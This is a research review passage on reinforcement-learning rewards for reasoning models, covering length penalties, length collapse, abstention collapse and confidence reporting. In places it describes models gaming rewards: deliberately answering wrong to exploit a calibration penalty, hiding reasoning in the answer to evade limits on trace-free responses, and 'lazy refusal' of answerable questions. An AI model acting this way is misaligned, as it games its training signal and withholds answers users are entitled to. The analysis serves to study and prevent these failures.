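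Groups with only wrong answers are fairly rare. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails in all 16 rollouts 2.8% of the time. With a 70% chance, this almost never happens. Groups with only correct answers are far more common for a model that starts at 88.8% on MATH500. If it solves an easy problem 98% of the time, 72% of its groups for that problem contain no errors.

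The brevity bonus has the same effect in all-correct groups as a length penalty has in all-wrong ones. The advantages depend only on length, and normalisation cancels α. Easy problems therefore train the model at full strength to be brief, even when its responses are already short. Lee and colleagues describe this as a second, chance route to collapse. It seems to explain their results better than the all-wrong groups do, since it applies to all five runs.

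Their monitoring data don't fit the idea of explosive updates very well either. Groups whose rewards are all identical contribute nothing to the update, and in runs that collapsed, the share of such groups rose above half about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

Policy-gradient training compares the rewards of sampled responses and never uses the reward's slope. This weakens Lee and colleagues' view that threshold penalties are safe because the reward is flat on both sides of the threshold. If one of four wrong answers exceeds the threshold, its advantage is −1.73 and each of the others gets 0.58, so the pressure to shorten answers is as strong as under a continuous penalty. The important difference is that this pressure stops once every response is below the threshold, while a continuous penalty keeps rewarding the shortest response, however short the others have become.

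### How abstentions affect short errors

None of the experiments on length collapse discussed here let the model abstain. When a model can abstain, a length-based penalty can have another unwanted effect.

Suppose a group contains two abstentions, a short wrong answer with ℓ = 0.05 and a long one with ℓ = 0.75. With λ = 0.25 and β = 1, the rewards are 0, 0, −0.3 and −1.0. The mean is −0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.41.

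| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0 | 0.80 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0.80 |
| Short wrong answer | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| Long wrong answer | −1.0 | −1.65 |

The short wrong answer has a slightly positive advantage because the long wrong answer pulls the mean reward below the short one's reward. Training therefore makes the short wrong answer a little more likely. Under a fixed penalty, both wrong answers would have an advantage of −1.

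In a group like this, the short error gets a positive advantage whenever the long one loses more than three times as many points as the short one. A larger λ prevents this. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the short error loses 1.1 points and the long one loses 2.5, which gives the short one an advantage of −0.19. This is another reason to set λ high enough to discourage short guesses before adding a length term.

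A larger λ doesn't help when every rollout is wrong, because the shortest one always has a positive advantage. Resetting any positive advantage on a wrong answer to zero would discourage the longer errors without reinforcing the shorter ones. This seems worth trying, but it is untested in these studies.

### Applying the length reward to all answers or only correct ones

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop reasoning once it had enough information. For each problem, they sampled three full responses, then made nine shorter ones by cutting off each response's reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% and prompting for an answer. In the standard version, shorter correct answers received a higher reward, and wrong answers received no length reward. In another version, the length reward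 applied to wrong answers too. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| No length reward | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Length reward for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length reward for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Extending the length reward to wrong answers reduced accuracy by 3 points and removed almost all of the shortening. The model did worse on both measures than one trained without any length reward, though it didn't collapse.

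Han, Huang and colleagues say that the reward treated short wrong answers and long correct ones as about equally good. Their settings suggest that it could even favour the short wrong answers. If wrong answers used the same formula as correct ones, the shortest response in a group could earn 1.19 for brevity even if it was wrong, while the longest correct response would earn 0.95 for correctness and brevity together. The proposed reward rules this out because every wrong answer scores below zero and every correct one scores 1. The result is therefore a good argument against giving wrong answers a bonus for brevity, but a weaker one against penalising long ones.

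In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the *Kimi k1.5* length penalty, which deducts points for long wrong answers. They applied it from the start of training to a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve logic puzzles. Responses soon became very short, accuracy became unstable, and the model tried a narrower range of approaches.

When the researchers applied the length term only to correct answers, they avoided the most severe collapse. This is the best evidence here that penalising long errors can do harm, and it fits the concern that such a penalty discourages long attempts before the model has learned to finish them. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that penalty, because the researchers also began measuring length against other correct answers instead of the whole group.

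The penalty's effect also depended on when it was introduced. When Yuan and colleagues first trained the model without a length penalty and added the same *Kimi k1.5* penalty in a later stage, average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 79% to 82% and final responses shortened from 2,632 tokens to 763. Penalising long errors therefore did not always cause collapse, and it seems most dangerous while the model is still learning to solve the problems.

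### Long correct answers can lose out too

Restricting the length term to correct answers creates a different problem, because training can then discourage a correct answer for being long. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with six responses, three wrong and three correct. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Under the usual reward, each correct response has an advantage of 1. A length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while wrong answers still score 0. The mean is now about 0.26, so the longest correct answer is below average. Its advantage falls to about −0.17, and training makes it less likely even though half the group is wrong.

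Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a technical report on the small Metis-1.6 language models, found the same problem in a simpler reward. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. A wrong answer earned 0. If a share p of the group is correct and half of those answers are short, the group's mean reward is

p × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75p

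The reward for a long correct answer is below this mean when 0.5 < 0.75p, that is, when p is above two thirds. In a group of 16, that means at least 11 correct answers. Once the model solves a problem this often, training discourages every correct answer longer than the median.

Vollmer used this reward to train a copy of the larger Metis-1.6 model on mathematics and science. By step 40, accuracy had risen from 35.9% to 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 12.1% to 36.4% on a competition mathematics set. The mathematics score reached 42.4% at step 50, but by step 78 accuracy had fallen to 34.3% on GPQA Diamond and 24.2% on mathematics. More groups had passed the two-thirds mark by then, and Vollmer attributes the decline to negative advantages for valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens.

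This explanation is plausible, though it comes from a single run. Vollmer points out that responses were already short at step 40, when scores were still rising, so brevity alone was not the cause. However, median length on the science questions fell further, from 1,122 tokens to 676, so the later responses may have been too short.

Vollmer's remedy is to reset any negative advantage on a correct answer to zero. Vollmer trained three other specialised copies with this change, and one of them improved from 12.1% to 33.3% on the competition mathematics set. But Vollmer didn't repeat the run that had gone wrong, so the remedy hasn't been tested directly. The change also doesn't remove the pressure to be brief. Reinforcing short correct answers still makes long ones less likely, since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one.

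DRPO compares correct answers only with one another, giving each a positive weight that is larger for shorter answers. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and the strongest setting Li and colleagues tried, the three correct answers in their example would have weights of about 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. Training still encourages the longest answer, but much less than the others.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut average length from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 with a 2.6% loss in accuracy. A competing method that also used length rewards cut length from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 with a 7.1% loss. At its best setting, DRPO averaged 71.4% on four mathematics sets. HAPO, which deducts points for long wrong answers, averaged 59.6% with 1,717 tokens. DRPO also replaces GRPO's training objective, so its advantage can't all be attributed to how it treats length.

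The basic proposed reward avoids this problem because it has no length term for correct answers. Every correct answer earns 1, the highest possible score, so its advantage is never negative. Adding a brevity bonus for correct answers brings the problem back, but an error penalty makes it less severe by lowering the group's mean score. In Vollmer's reward, long correct answers start to get a negative advantage when 67% of the group's answers are correct. Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would raise that threshold to 86%.

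### Ways to prevent collapse

Yuan and colleagues' "lazy length penalty" penalises length only where doing so seems safe. It applies only to correct answers, and only once they are a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct one (200 in the logic experiments). It switches off whenever accuracy in the current batch is more than 5 percentage points below the best so far.

On the logic puzzles, average accuracy was 93% with the lazy penalty and 79% without a length penalty. The lazy penalty also cut the average response length over all of training from 1,477 tokens to 889, which reduced the compute needed for training. In three mathematics experiments, it cut length during training by 11% to 33% and changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. Removing the 200-token allowance made responses shorter but less accurate, and so did keeping the penalty on regardless of accuracy.

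Training could likewise start with a fixed penalty for wrong answers and add the length term once accuracy has stopped rising. For problems the model has already solved, the length penalty could begin only when a wrong answer is longer than the shortest correct one. HAPO similarly exempts wrong answers up to that length, but it doesn't wait for accuracy to settle.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the training algorithm matters more than the shape of the length penalty. They used the simplest penalty, which cuts responses off at 4,000 tokens and gives unfinished ones a score of zero. Wrong answers already score zero, so the penalty changes the scores only of responses that would have been correct.

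With ordinary GRPO, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model became steadily less accurate on AIME 2024 as its responses shortened. The researchers then divided advantages by the standard deviation across the whole batch of 512 problems instead of within each group. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher for roughly the same number of tokens.

With this change to the proposed reward, tiny differences in length would have only tiny effects, and the size of β would matter in every group. Among the four wrong answers from earlier, with 1,000 to 1,030 tokens, the shortest scores only 0.004 points above the group's mean when β = 1 and the maximum is 4,096 tokens. If the standard deviation across the batch is 0.5, its advantage is about 0.007 instead of 1.34. At β = 0.01, it would be a hundred times smaller.

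The full DLER method makes two more changes. It allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, many of which are words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. It also discards groups in which all responses score zero or all score one. At the start of training, nearly half of all problems had no successful response within the limit. Later, up to about 40% had only successful responses, and these easy problems pushed the model towards responses much shorter than the limit.

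| Model | Average tokens before / after | AIME 2024 before / after | OlympiadBench before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10,499 / 2,466 | 29.8% / 34.4% | 44.1% / 48.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7,747 / 2,405 | 55.4% / 55.6% | 58.2% / 60.5% |

Wrong answers shortened more than correct ones, even though the reward contained no length penalty aimed at errors. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct responses fell from an average of 245 reasoning steps to 108, and its wrong ones from 736 to 131. If the main goal is to prevent very long wrong answers, a simple length limit may be mostly sufficient without the βℓ term. The fixed error penalty would still be needed to discourage short guesses.

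Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, keeps the brevity bonus for correct answers and adjusts it during training. It measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The bonus starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds steady. If accuracy drops by 2 percentage points or more, the bonus shrinks by 5% at a time.

After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens, compared with 88.8% and 5,553 tokens before training. Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3%, with 46% fewer tokens. But on the hardest fifth of the MATH500 difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from a single training run. Training with the simpler reward (β = 0) survived in one run and collapsed in another, so one success isn't enough to show that ACOER prevents collapse. ACOER's adjustments to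 the bonus also have little effect when every answer in a group is correct, because GRPO's normalisation then cancels the size of the bonus.

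## Does rewarding "I don't know" teach a model to stop answering?

A reward that makes abstaining worthwhile can teach a model to abstain on questions it could have answered. In the extreme case, called abstention collapse, the model stops answering almost entirely, as the logic-puzzle model did at an error penalty of 20. When errors lose many points, we would expect a model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, but we still need to explain why it also abstains on questions where answering would earn points.

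### How abstention spreads

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, trace the spread to how policy-gradient training works. Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the answering threshold at 82%. Four fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right. The rest are easy, and its chance is 95%. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. A model that starts by answering everything therefore averages about −2.4 points per question.

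Hard questions dominate the early updates, and these updates make the model less willing to answer. If that willingness is partly shared across questions, the model also becomes less willing to answer the easy ones. The mean reward still climbs towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Answering only the easy questions would earn about 0.15 points per question, but a shortfall that small is hard to notice after a climb from −2.4.

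Two forces could bring the answers back, namely the reward for answering easy questions and the KL term, which pulls the model towards its starting point. Both weaken as answering becomes rare. Let s be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and let v be the log-odds of s, which training adjusts. If p is again the chance of being right, then

change in v from the reward ∝ s(1 − s) × (p − λ(1 − p))

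change in v from the KL term ∝ −w × s(1 − s) × (v − v₀)

where w is the weight of the KL term and v₀ is the starting value of v. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which approaches zero as s does. The table shows the two changes for a model that initially attempted 88% of questions, with w = 0.01.

| Chance of attempting an answer | Hard question: push towards abstaining | Easy question: push towards answering | KL pull towards answering |
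|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.0007 | 0.00009 |

The KL pull never reaches 3% of the push from a hard question. The total KL penalty is also limited, since abstaining on everything would add only about 0.02 points at this weight. Standard training averages the KL term over the current model's responses. Che and colleagues show that a KL term in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference copy's responses, would preserve some answers because the penalty grows without limit as their probability approaches zero.

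### The conditions for collapse

The proof requires the overall share of correct answers to be below λ/(1 + λ), so that answering everything loses points on average. The same part of the model must decide whether to answer each question, and it must rely on a bounded signal, so that it can't easily separate easy questions from hard ones. The model must also be able to choose to abstain during training. In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any of these conditions prevents the collapse. For instance, if every question had its own adjustable value of v, training with a small KL weight would end up close to Chow's rule.

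These models are much simpler than a language model. The main theorem covers a decision rule with four adjustable numbers that takes one fixed signal about each question as input and learns by idealised, continuous policy-gradient updates. An extension covers whole written responses, but only if answers and abstentions use separate parameters and the answers don't improve too quickly. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for both, so the proofs don't apply to it. The proofs also describe a long plateau, after which the model can start answering again.

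The condition on average accuracy fits Bottman and Oblomkov's results. The model stopped answering when the penalty was far above break-even but kept answering when it was slightly above.

It is harder to explain why TruthRL avoided collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions came with documents, so answering everything may not have lost points. This explanation fits the main run but not the one that gave 0.5 points for abstaining. In that run, the threshold was well above the model's initial accuracy, yet the model still answered most questions. Low average accuracy therefore isn't enough to cause collapse.

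Che and colleagues also argue that the condition is common. When Artificial Analysis launched its factual recall test in 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 models had a negative net score, which suggests that training them at λ = 1 would at first have pushed them towards abstaining. That inference assumes that the models abstain according to their confidence, and it is out of date for the best models. At its December 2026 scores, Claude Fable 5.2 would have a net score of zero at a penalty of about 6.6.

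### Collapse in language models

The strongest evidence comes from experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that the model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of them and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The threshold was 82%. Each response had to begin with a token marking it as an answer or an abstention, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would try to answer.

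They then tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would attempt an answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL term. The median on the easy questions stayed at 100%, so the hard questions must have caused the collapse. By the end of the main runs, the gradients of both the reward and the KL term were practically zero on a test batch.

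A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed, although that model started out more cautious and attempted only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. By step 8,000, the median probability of answering an easy question was back at 100%, but the mean was only 65%, so the model still left many of them unanswered. The logic-puzzle model trained at λ = 10 had a milder version of this recovery.

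These experiments show that a real language model, outside the class of models that the proofs cover, can stop answering questions it knows. They don't show how often this would happen in normal training. Che and colleagues designed the mix of questions to meet their condition, and putting the whole decision on one token probably made the collapse faster. The experiments did not test abstentions that the model could word freely.

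### Rare answers erase the size of the penalty

GRPO adds a further problem by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Take a group of G rollouts with one answer, which earns r, and G − 1 abstentions, which earn 0. The mean reward is r/G, so the answer differs from the mean by r(G − 1)/G. The standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second gives

advantage of the answer = +√(G − 1) if it is correct, −√(G − 1) if it is wrong

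The advantage doesn't depend on the size of r. In a group of 16, a single wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 point or 100.

When answers are this rare, correct and wrong ones have equal and opposite effects on training, so training encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With λ = 4.5, it encourages the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, even though the intended threshold is 82%. Once answers become common again, the intended penalty takes effect and discourages them. Che and colleagues calculate that the model would settle at roughly one answer per group on such questions, so the group size would determine how often it abstains.

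The same derivation shows that the length scaling in the proposed reward cancels out. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens, λ = 0.25 and β = 1, a wrong answer of 200 tokens loses 0.30 points and one of 3,900 tokens loses 1.20. But if each is in its own group of 16 where the other 15 responses are "I don't know", both have an advantage of −3.87. Standard GRPO then divides by the response's own length, so it discourages each token of the short answer almost 20 times as strongly as each token of the long one, which reverses the intended scaling.

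This matters most once the model abstains most of the time. If it answers 1% of the time, 93% of the groups of 16 with any answers have exactly one. If a group has two wrong answers of different lengths, the longer one still gets the more negative advantage.

Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the size of the penalty and, with equal weight per token, the length scaling. But it would not prevent the collapse, because Che and colleagues used an estimator of this kind in their language-model experiments. Discarding groups in which every rollout abstains, as DAPO does, doesn't help either, because it produces the same expected change per rollout and only uses more rollouts for each step.

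### Collapse under small penalties and rewards

Collapse can happen without a large penalty. *KARL* reports it at λ = 1 for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions typed into a search engine. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely. Before training, the model was right in about 41% of its attempts, below the 50% threshold, so the condition on average accuracy held.

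*KARL* attributes the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common type of group that influences abstention. In these groups, an abstention gets a positive advantage however low its reward is, as long as the reward for a wrong answer is lower.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so answering earned more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeded 5%. Without the abstention reward, the same training reached 49% accuracy. With it, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

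GRPO's normalisation probably explains this. In a group that contains only errors and abstentions, a reward difference of 0.05 points has the same effect as a difference of a full point, and a model that hasn't yet learned to search presumably produces many such groups. Zhang and colleagues add that abstaining is much easier than searching, which biases the model towards what they call "lazy refusal".

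The collapse did not occur when they first trained the model on 5,000 worked examples, which brought its accuracy to 53%. Even with 0.8 points for abstaining, that model abstained on only 44% of questions. The model's accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

*KARL* uses the other rollouts in the group to judge whether the model should abstain. If at least one is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions instead use the ordinary reward for correct answers, so that their groups contribute nothing when no answer is correct. The second stage uses the group-based reward for every question.

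The table gives the results on Natural Questions as percentages of questions answered correctly and wrongly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (correct / wrong) | Qwen 2.5 7B (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 44.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 63.0 |
| Ternary reward, λ = 1 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 |
| *KARL* | 42.7 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 24.2 |

Both models answered more questions correctly than under the ternary reward, but they also made more errors. About 60% of Llama's additional answers were right, so the change is worthwhile at λ = 1. Only about 43% of Qwen's were right, so Qwen did worse than under the ternary reward by the same standard. Both models improved on the reliability score that *KARL* uses.

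The extra errors follow from the reward, because a single lucky guess in a group makes abstaining earn the same reward as a wrong answer. In a group of eight attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one is correct 57% of the time. The reward then discourages abstaining on a question the model nearly always gets wrong.

The first stage also has to preserve some abstentions. When every first-stage question used the ordinary reward, Llama stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. When no first-stage questions used the ordinary reward, the final model abstained on 50% of questions and got 36% right.

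AWA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' method, measures the model's success rate on each question before training with the abstention reward. An abstention then earns 1 − p^γ, where p is that success rate (set to at least 5%) and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. At their preferred setting, γ = 0.2, an abstention earns 0.45 points if p is 5% and 0.13 if p is 50%. Answering has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 25%. At γ = 1, that threshold would be 50%, so the courage factor is in effect another way to set the answering threshold.

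A second part of the method acts more directly against collapse. If the model abstains more often than the measured success rates imply, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 if the whole batch abstains. Wrong answers earn 0, which is then more than an abstention earns. This can only work while some groups still contain an attempt, since a group of only abstentions has no differences in reward.

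Starting from the model trained on worked examples, AWA-RL got 52.9% of questions right and 27.9% wrong. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining gave about the same error rate, 27.3%, but only 48.8% correct answers. Without the worked examples, AWA-RL reached 45.9% accuracy and abstained on about a quarter of questions, whereas even a fixed reward of 0.05 had led to collapse. All these results come from one model.

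*TIAR* keeps the ternary reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstentions after normalisation, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that were correct. Suppose a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, so that p̂ is 25%. The abstentions' advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.88, and the correct answer's stays at 1.89. Adding the same 0.5 to the abstentions' reward before normalisation would have reduced the correct answer's advantage to 1.26, because it raises the group's mean. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, that simpler approach lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

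The adjustment changes sign at p̂ = 50%, the same threshold that the ternary reward sets at λ = 1, so it strengthens the existing pressure on both sides of the threshold without moving it. In groups with only errors and abstentions, it adds a full point to the abstentions' advantage, which could make collapse into abstention more likely if such groups dominate.

The measured benefit is small. *TIAR* had a better F1 score for abstention on 17 of 31 test sets, which is close to what chance would produce. This score combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified. Each result comes from one run of 20 steps. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave worse results than either leaving it out or using it in full, which suggests a lot of random variation between runs.

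### Penalising unnecessary abstentions

If the training data marks which questions have an answer, the reward can penalise abstaining on those. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions, about 30% of which lacked information needed to answer them. On those questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. They compared three penalties for abstaining on these questions.

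| Reward for abstaining on an answerable question | Answerable: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Unanswerable: abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 / 17.7 / 36.2 | 82.4 |
| −0.5 | 57.1 / 20.1 / 22.8 | 63.9 |
| −1 | 57.2 / 22.4 / 20.4 | 68.1 |

The penalty of 0.5 points recovered 11 correct answers per hundred answerable questions and added about 2 errors. It also made the model much less likely to abstain when it should. Doubling the penalty changed little. Both penalties make an abstention on an answerable question score lower than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, as Gu and colleagues' reward does.

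Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, separate the two cases by letting the model either call a problem unsolvable or say that the problem is beyond its capabilities. The second response earns points only when the group's accuracy is below a target, which rises during training. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable loses 0.5 points, while an ordinary wrong answer earns 0.

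They justify the 0.5-point penalty with a calculation for a weak model that can solve only 10% of solvable problems. If u is the model's estimate of the chance that a problem is unsolvable, attempting it earns 0.1 × (1 − u) on average, and calling it unsolvable earns u − 0.5 × (1 − u). The model should therefore attempt the problem if u is below 37.5%. Without the penalty, the threshold would be about 9%, and a weak model would soon learn to call nearly every problem unsolvable.

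Peng and colleagues tested the penalty on puzzles, mazes and competition mathematics, with and without unsolvable problems in the training data. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it.

| Model | Unsolvable problems in training? | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 22.2% / 26.5% | 68.8% / 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 21.6% / 24.2% | 85.0% / 74.2% |
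| Qwen3-4B | No | 57.7% / 65.2% | 62.6% / 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 60.6% / 62.6% | 84.8% / 81.5% |

Without unsolvable problems in training, a model could only lose points by calling a problem unsolvable, and the smaller model almost stopped doing so. When training included such problems, the penalty slightly raised accuracy on solvable ones, and detection of unsolvable ones fell by much less. Larger penalties seem to add little accuracy. After 40 steps, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points increased the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.0% to 47.9% but reduced detection from 75.8% to 69.4%.

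### Training confidence reports instead

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Only after training does a separate rule replace answers with "I don't know" when c is below the threshold. In their experiments, the reward was

2y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR, an earlier method, also combines correctness with a squared penalty of this kind.

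If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence c equals p. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(p − c). Because the model answers every time, this gradient isn't weakened by missing answers, and a model that reports too little confidence still gets the full correction.

The 2y term matters because the squared penalty alone would encourage deliberate mistakes. Under that penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right that honestly reports a confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average. It would earn 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0. Adding the 2y term raises the average for the honest attempt to 1.39 and leaves the deliberate mistake at 1. Che and colleagues show that the weight on correctness must be above 1 to remove this incentive at every level of accuracy.

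In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which the model's confidence was above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 94% accuracy and confidence above the threshold on 98% of questions. Neither model stopped answering, but this was almost certain because training included no option to abstain.

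It is less clear how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. The average squared error was 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger. If these figures cover the same questions as the accuracies, a model that always reported its average accuracy would have scored almost the same, at about 0.22 and 0.055. The reports also came from a small trained component that reads the model's internal state after the prompt, not from anything the model wrote. Whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words this way remains untested.

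This approach could still use a penalty that grows with length. The rule applied after training could withhold an answer unless the model's confidence meets the threshold that rises with length. GRPO's normalisation couldn't distort the rule, because the rule would play no part in training. But the penalty would no longer teach the model to write shorter wrong answers.

### Could a length penalty make collapse more likely?

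None of these studies tested how a length penalty affects abstention collapse, so the following is inference. The simplest concern is that penalising long errors more heavily can make the average reward for answering negative. Suppose a model is right 35% of the time and λ is 0.25. Answering everything then earns an average of 0.19 points per question. With β = 1 and wrong answers that average half the maximum length, it loses 0.14, so the length term has created the first condition for collapse in a training set that was previously safe.

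An abstention can also be among the shortest responses a model writes. Standard GRPO divides by response length, so each token of a 20-token abstention gets 100 times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token answer with the same advantage. This strongly reinforces the first few words of "I don't know" when abstaining scores above the group's average, and discourages them just as strongly when it scores below. Dividing by length therefore speeds up whichever shift is already under way, towards abstaining or towards answering.

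Length collapse could also lead to abstention collapse. If the length penalty leads a model to stop reasoning before it has solved a problem, its accuracy falls and more questions drop below the answering threshold. The model then abstains on those questions and gets less practice at solving them.

Some observations are consistent with these concerns. In *Abstain-R1*, the model's responses became steadily shorter during most of training as it learned to abstain, although its reward had no length term. The search agents that abstained on everything also avoided a long task by doing so. Neither result shows what a length penalty would add. In the closest test, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a general length penalty did not cause a collapse, but the reward counted abstentions as correct only on unanswerable questions.

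A length penalty might also reduce the risk in some cases, if the model responds by writing shorter answers instead of abstaining. Training the same model with and without the length term, on questions where answering everything roughly breaks even, could show which effect is stronger. It would be better to track how often the model attempts questions that it gets right when forced to answer than to track the mean reward, which rises during a collapse.

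## Should the penalty count the reasoning, the answer, or both?

So far ℓ has measured the combined length of the reasoning trace and the answer, but the two do different harm when the answer is wrong. A long failed trace mostly wastes computation, while the user reads the answer and may believe it. Special markers usually open and close the trace, so a reward function can count their lengths separately.

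### Three ways to count length

Suppose a wrong response has 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of answer, and the maximum is 4,096 tokens. The table shows the response's penalty at λ = 0.25 and β = 1. The last column shows the penalty if the model moves most of the reasoning into the answer.

| What the penalty counts | 3,000 tokens of trace, 200 of answer | 100 tokens of trace, 3,100 of answer |
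|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| Trace only | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Both | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Counting only the answer discourages long, confident explanations of wrong results and lets the model reason at length without penalty. But the model can also lower its penalty by keeping its argument in the reasoning trace and stating only the result. The answer then contains fewer false statements but gives the reader less to check.

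Counting only the reasoning trace discourages wasted computation. *Think Right* (2025) measures length this way, although its length reward applies only to correct answers. If a penalty on wrong answers counts only the trace, the model can lower it by ending the trace immediately and reasoning in the answer. This saves no computation, and the user receives 3,100 tokens of text that leads to a wrong result.

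If the penalty counts both the reasoning and the answer, the model can't reduce it by moving text from one to the other. But the model then has a reason to cut whatever contributes least to being right, which may be the explanation for the reader. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on responses with the summary between the reasoning trace and the final answer removed. Average length fell from 8,295 tokens to 7,475, and accuracy stayed at about 70%. They warn that leaving out the summary may make responses harder to read.

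### Reasoning moves into the answer

Models do move their reasoning from the trace into the answer when the reward favours it. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines AutoThink, a method that gives a correct answer 2 points without a trace and 1 point with one. AutoThink classifies a response as "non-thinking" if it begins by closing the trace. After the first stage of training, these "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11,976 for the others. One of them contained many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and closed the trace a second time before giving its answer.

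To discourage hidden reasoning in responses without a trace, Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit for these responses on each question. The limit is twice the average length of the text that follows the trace in the model's other responses to that question. A longer response earns −2, even if it is correct. A single limit for all questions works less well, because a full trace for an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one. With their method, models used about half as many tokens as before training and became more accurate. Fewer than 10% of the responses without a trace still contained hidden reasoning. In principle, a model could raise the limit by writing longer solutions after its traces.

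Some reasoning moves into the answer even without a reward for skipping the trace. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied three hybrid models, which can respond with or without a trace, after training on mathematics in the no-trace mode. They measured the average difference between each original model's internal activity in the two modes. Adding that difference to the original model's activity, without training, recovered 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy. Reversing the shift that training had caused in nine improved versions removed about 55% of the gain on average. The same intervention in a random direction had almost no effect.

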